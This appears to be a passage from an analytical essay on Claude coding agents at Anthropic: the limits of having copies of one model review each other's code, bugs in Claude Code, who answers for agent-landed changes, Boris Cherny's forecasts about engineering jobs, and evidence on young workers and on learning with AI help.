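Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and 10% of bugs are a kind this model never notices. Each copy still misses 20% of bugs overall, so it misses one in nine of the remaining bugs. About 10.1% of all bugs, or 101 out of 1,000, then get past all three copies. Adding more copies can't bring that number below 100.

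Nobody knows how large Claude's blind spot is. Giving the agents different personas or a fresh context may shrink it, because a reviewer misses some problems only because it was looking elsewhere. These changes will not help agents catch problems that the model lacks the knowledge to recognize.

The developer who writes as paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the agents hunting for bugs, the agents voting on the findings and the security reviewer in Anthropic's October account are all Claude. Paddo's own routine adds a review by another company's model. In about five weeks of logs, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those found a serious bug. One bug would have counted a refund twice, and another would have let one user read another's files.

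The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. The results also weren't compared with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

Paddo's other experiments are better evidence that models repeat their mistakes. In one coding task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Gemini model passed them every time. But these experiments involved writing code rather than reviewing it, and in another task every company's model failed. A reviewing model from a second company would probably catch some of the mistakes the first company's model misses, but not all of them.

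Ordinary tests also help, because running a program can expose a fault that every reader missed. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends tests that run the whole program, tests of rules that should hold for any input, and tests that compare two versions. Still, if Claude misunderstands what the program should do, it may write a test that checks for the wrong thing.

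### The effect of more code

Even good code review has to improve if the amount of code keeps growing. Suppose a team writes 100 bugs a month and catches 80% of them, so it misses 20. If its output rises 3.5 times, which is Cherny's May estimate for Anthropic's engineers, and nothing else changes, it writes 350 bugs and misses 70. To get back to 20, it has to catch about 94% of its bugs or make fewer mistakes in the first place.

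Opus 4.5 wrote all of Cherny's code in December 2025. He thinks it introduced about two bugs that month, and that he would have introduced about 20 if he had written the same code by hand.

He did not also write the code by hand for comparison, so the figure of 20 is a guess. METR's first trial showed that developers' guesses about how much AI helps them can be far off.

The two bugs are also surprisingly few. At his stated pace of 10 to 20 pull requests a day, Cherny would have opened 300 to 600 in a month. Anthropic's review tool found an average of 0.5 issues per pull request even in those under 50 lines, and at that rate a month of his pull requests would have at least 150 issues. Cherny was probably counting only bugs that got past testing and review and that people had noticed by the end of the month.

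A better comparison comes from Anthropic's October staff study, where engineers reverted agents' code no more often than hand-written code. This supports the view that Claude makes about as few serious mistakes as Anthropic's engineers do, but it is little evidence for a tenfold improvement.

### Faults in Claude Code itself

Users complained in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

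One was an ordinary bug that made Claude keep forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic wanted to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it on every later turn. The faulty change had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests and use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in old sessions and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

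Anthropic later ran its review tool on the same change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other codebases involved, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The reviewer's lack of information may have been part of the problem. Anthropic tested only one bug, which it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would catch similar bugs.

The other two changes were poor decisions rather than coding errors. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code respond faster, and it later told the model to keep its answers short, which made the model's code worse. In both cases the software did what its developers intended, so a reviewer looking for bugs would have found none. Anthropic's internal tests had not shown a serious problem with either change, and user complaints led the company to reverse the first.

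### Knowledge and responsibility

Code review used to teach engineers about their own system. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this was a lucky side effect: people could read code faster than they could write it. The essay *socialize the plan* (2026) also counts learning, teaching and talking to colleagues among the benefits of review, and its author's team is not ready to give it up.

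An agent can help with this. Shihipar says people on the Claude Code team sometimes prepare a separate explanation of a complex change for its reviewers, and anyone can ask Claude how a piece of code works. But engineers learn from an explanation only if they read it, and they have little reason to when a change needs no human approval.

Anthropic said in October that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That is probably true of most large programs, including ones people wrote by hand. But in the past, someone usually understood each part, because one person had written it and another had read it. The code owners still understand the critical parts of Claude Code, but it is less clear who understands the rest.

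Responsibility is the part of code review that an agent is least able to take over. In spring 2025 Wu told Latent Space that whoever merges a change must take responsibility for its quality, and the October account has the same rule, "You land it, you own it". paddo notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

The rule is easy to apply when an engineer asks for a change and then merges it. By July, however, an agent called Claude Tag was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. It can watch a Slack channel for bug reports, write a fix without being asked and tag the engineer who last worked on that code. That engineer may have to answer for a change they neither requested nor wrote, and will need time to understand it.

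Anthropic's advice to customers is more cautious than its own practice on Claude Code's outer layers. Its *AI in the PR review loop* tells them to require a code owner's approval and to have people judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable.

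## Junior engineers, job titles and the number of jobs

Agents now write nearly all the code on Cherny's team and approve some of it, so companies may need fewer engineers, or may stop calling them engineers. Cherny has made three forecasts about this. Press reports tend to treat them as one forecast, though each could come true without the others.

### Three forecasts

On Lenny's Podcast in February 2026, Cherny said that "the title software engineer is going to start to go away" by the end of the year and that "builder" would replace it. That version comes from the preview at the start of the episode, and Munis (2026) quoted it in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. In the full conversation, according to Versolexis's transcript, Cherny limited the forecast to "some places" and added that everyone might instead become a product manager who codes. The headline on Munis's article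 made a stronger claim than either version, that software engineers themselves could go extinct in 2026.

In late May, Cherny told Platformer that "a lot of companies will need fewer engineers", because each engineer gets more done. He said a lot of others will need many more, because they can now start more products. He gave no numbers or date, so almost any outcome would fit his prediction.

Cherny made his boldest forecast in the same interview, when Casey Newton asked whether there would be more or fewer engineers in three years. He answered that if you count people who write code or use agents to write it, "there will be 100 times more of them than there are today". In his introduction, Newton describes this as "100 times more engineers". But a lawyer who gets an agent to build an intake form would count under Cherny's wording and probably not under Newton's.

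If 30 million people write code today, a hundredfold increase would bring the total to 3 billion, more than a third of humanity. The forecast is plausible only if it includes people who occasionally ask an agent for a small program.

### The builder role

Cherny cites his own team as evidence for the new title. Its product manager, designer, data scientist and finance person all write code. The team's manager, Fiona Fung, had not coded for 15 years before she joined. On Lenny's Podcast, though, he put the overlap between engineering, design and product management at about 50% and expected all three roles to persist in the short term. He still codes more than the product manager, who does more of the planning and coordination.

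This can happen easily at Anthropic, since Cherny says the company screens people in every role for technical ability. The hackathon for Opus 4.7 is more informative. Most of the winners, including an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter, were not professional engineers. At Spotify, anyone with an idea can have a working prototype in an hour or two, according to Anthropic's interview with the company's chief architect.

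These examples are mostly prototypes, though. The mid-2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a warning from Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, that executives who build a quick prototype don't see the 90% of the work needed to finish the product.

In an informal poll by the podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, 70% of engineers and product managers said they enjoyed their jobs more since adopting AI tools. 55% of designers said the same, while 20% of designers said they enjoyed their jobs less.

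### Titles, postings and layoffs

A job title can become less common while the work it describes grows. US statisticians have counted programmers separately from software engineers for more than two decades. Programmers mostly turn other people's specifications into code, and their number has been shrinking for much of that time.

The title "software engineer" was still in use in autumn 2026, even at Anthropic, whose October study of its own staff counted engineers and surveyed managers in software engineering. A few companies may have switched to "builder", which would be enough to make the cautious version of Cherny's forecast correct.

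Job advertisements for software developers have recovered somewhat. FRED's index *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, which sets February 2020 at 100, rose from 67.4 in early December 2025 to 72.1 on 1 May 2026, during the months when coding agents were spreading fastest. In June, software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings in general were about where they had been, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The FRED index groups jobs by type of work, so it can't show whether employers are changing job titles.

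Several companies have blamed layoffs on AI, but the essay finds other causes in every case it examined. For example, the payments company Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic, and an activist investor was pressing the social media company Snap to cut costs. New York State asks employers to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, employers had reported laying off about 25,000 workers, but only one company, Nespresso, had ticked the box, for 46 of them. Employers may have reasons to leave the box blank, but many also cut jobs before AI can do the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because of AI they were already using.

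### The argument for more jobs

Cherny's optimism depends on software getting cheaper and on demand for it growing faster than each person's output. The hundredfold forecast also depends on counting the new makers of software as engineers.

Code has certainly become cheaper, but writing it is only part of the cost of software. In studies the essay cites, developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so eliminating that work would multiply an engineer's output by 1.1 to 2.6. Another study it cites, of 100,000 GitHub developers, found that agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

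The more productive engineers become, the more demand has to grow to keep them all employed. Suppose 100 engineers meet all the demand for software, and then each starts to produce 3.5 times as much, which is Cherny's May figure for Anthropic. If demand doubles, about 57 engineers are enough. If it grows 3.5-fold, all 100 keep their jobs, and if it grows sevenfold, there is work for 200. With a productivity gain of only 30%, as in the GitHub study, employment would rise if demand grew by more than that.

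Economists measure how demand responds to price with price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price of software falls in proportion to the rise in output per person, jobs increase only if the elasticity is above 1. If output per person rose 3.5-fold, employment would rise by 87% with an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by 47% with an elasticity of 0.5.

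Past growth in programming jobs suggests that demand for software is elastic. The essay points out that the US had almost no programmers around 1950 and has millions now, although each one has become far more productive. It argues that there is no ceiling in sight, because almost all office work can use more software. But Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that the number of people in programming-heavy jobs in the US has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT appeared, though it is still growing, and that a slump in the industries that employ them doesn't explain the change. The essay puts the slowdown at about 3 percentage points of growth a year. It also notes that the study doesn't count self-employed people, so some of the missing coders may have started businesses.

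None of this comes close to a hundredfold increase in the number of engineers. If there were 100 times as many engineers, each producing 3.5 times as much, people would have to buy 350 times as much software. That implies a price elasticity of about 4.7, meaning a 10% price cut would raise sales by more than 60%.

The result is less extreme if the newcomers produce very little. Suppose that for every engineer there are 99 newcomers, each producing 5% of what an engineer produced before AI. Total output would then rise about 8.5 times, which is a lot but not absurd. But most of the newcomers would be making small tools for themselves, and few would be paid as engineers.

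The essay predicts that non-engineers won't take over serious software work. People had similar hopes for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but the essay argues that learning the syntax was never as hard as making good decisions and answering for the result. It cites a study in which code that people accepted from an agent without real supervision introduced security holes at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers in the study had volunteered, so the rate may not hold for other developers. The essay also acknowledges that the disagreement may partly be about what to call people who get computers to do new things.

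### The printing press and the tractor

Cherny often uses history to explain why he expects more people to make software. On Lenny's Podcast, he said that less than 1% of people could read in the mid-1400s, when scribes did the writing for lords and kings. After the printing press arrived, he said, more printed material appeared in 50 years than in the previous thousand, and global literacy rose to 70% over 200 years.

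The claim about the first 50 years roughly matches historians' estimates of book production in western Europe, but the claim about literacy is far off. World literacy reached 70% only in the late 20th century, more than 500 years after Gutenberg, and it took mass schooling as well as cheap books.

The analogy fits the hundredfold forecast quite well, since the ability to write spread from a small trade to most of the population. It is less reassuring about jobs, because most people who can write are not paid to do it, and the scribes lost most of their copying work. Cherny says a scribe of the time was glad to be free to draw and bind books instead, but Munis notes that Cherny didn't name the document this came from.

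Cherny told Platformer about the tractor to explain why change takes time. John Froelich built one in Iowa in the 1890s, and Cherny says tractors did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. The usual date for that is 1954, so it took about 60 years rather than 70. Cherny is more accurate about the reasons. Early tractors were expensive, farmers had to learn to use them, and a machine that worked for wheat did not work for corn. Electric power also spread slowly. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that factories began to adopt it in the 1890s, but that it overtook steam only around 1920 and the change was not complete until the 1940s.

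The comparison with the tractor works against Cherny on employment, because farming came to need far fewer people. The essay attributes the difference between farming and software to demand, since people can eat only so much but keep finding uses for software. If that is right, we can learn from the tractor how slowly a technology can spread, but little about the number of engineers.

Cherny calls the present change the same process "on a speed run". Adopting AI doesn't require a new machine on every farm, as adopting tractors did, and coding agents have spread quickly. But he also told Platformer that companies must reorganize their work around AI to benefit much from it, and that this takes time. The three years in his forecast are about a twentieth of the time tractors needed.

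### Advice to beginners

When Newton asked what a new computer science graduate should do, Cherny said that entry-level jobs still exist. He added that anyone at all entrepreneurial should start a company, because one person with agents can now do so much. Cherny started a company himself, and Anthropic sells tools to startups. He didn't say how often new founders fail, or how someone without savings should manage.

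He also thinks beginners have an advantage. When Claude Code had a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory until it crashes, Cherny began investigating it the traditional way, by taking a snapshot of the program's memory and studying it with special tools. A newer engineer asked Claude to find the leak, and Claude proposed a fix before Cherny had one. Cherny's experience with older models had taught him not to expect Claude to be able to do this.

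It's a good argument for trying agents on hard problems. But Claude followed the same method as Cherny, taking a snapshot and even writing its own small tool to analyze it. The newcomer saved time by leaving those steps to Claude. Someone who didn't know what a memory leak was would have had trouble describing the problem or judging the fix.

Cherny says engineers should still understand the layer beneath the one they work on, at least "for the next year or so". After that, he expects code to matter as little to most programmers as assembly language does now. He also advises people to become generalists and says the strongest engineers on his team combine product work with infrastructure or design.

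Cherny thinks the basics will matter for only a year or two, which is less time than a degree takes. A beginner training as a generalist must also learn several fields instead of one. A beginner who skips the basics will lose more if Cherny's timetable is wrong than one who learns them will lose if it is right.

### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect.

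Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and overall employment has held up.

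The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young people already in those jobs are no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Anthropic's technical hiring has also shifted away from juniors.

Software developers follow the same pattern. The July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines among those aged 22 to 25, smaller declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in the older groups.

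It is much harder to say how much AI has contributed to this. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, points out that AI models could do little in 2022. It also cites two studies which found that hiring in jobs exposed to AI began to fall after US interest rates started rising in March of that year, but before ChatGPT was released. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may make it less worthwhile to train young workers.

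Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for exposure to interest rates doesn't change it, though their measure may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Adjusting for remote work cuts it to 15 points, and leaving out computer jobs makes almost no difference. But adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts it to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. With all the adjustments together, the gap is 8 points and could be due to chance.

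Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. It may also correctly remove the effects of other causes, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The payroll data aren't enough to tell these effects apart.

Some of the decline also reversed a pandemic boom in jobs exposed to AI. But by late 2022 those jobs were back to their earlier position relative to others, and they have kept falling since. Interest rates also don't easily explain why the decline is steepest where people use AI to do tasks outright.

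ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 21 and 23 points.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, coding agents could not have caused most of it. The gap had already reached 15 of its 19 points by July 2025, five months after Claude Code's release and before most companies used agents heavily. The four points added since then are more relevant to the effects of agents, though other causes may have contributed to those too.

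### Learning to code with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help hinders learning. Shen did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The researchers gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

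The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper calls 17%, although it is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four people had it write everything, and they finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have learned more however they used the assistant.

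The software engineer Sean Goedecke questions the study's reputation as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber (Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*). The study measured what people remembered minutes after a short exercise they were told to finish as fast as possible. It also provides little evidence about beginners, since more than half the participants had at least seven years' experience and only four had three years or less.

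The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, much weaker than a 2026 agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, because people spend less time working out what to ask. That seems likely, but they did not test it. Going without AI may also be unrealistic, since in two early pilots 25 to 35% of the people told not to use it did so anyway.

### Who will check the agents

Fewer junior hires and less practice at debugging would both add to the shortage of senior engineers that Hochstein fears. Senior engineers are the people best able to check an agent's work. The shortage would take years to appear, because most of today's experienced engineers will keep working for another decade or more.

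No single company has much reason to train junior engineers, because training costs money now and a competitor can hire them later. A company also loses little by waiting if Cherny is right that understanding code will soon stop mattering. If he's wrong, the industry will lack experienced reviewers and won't be able to train them quickly.

Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that companies could keep training people without banning AI. The developers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored 26 points higher. A manager could ask junior engineers to find the cause of a bug before an agent fixes it, or to explain an agent's change before merging it. Both would slow the work a little, and a company that counts pull requests would notice the slowdown before any benefit.
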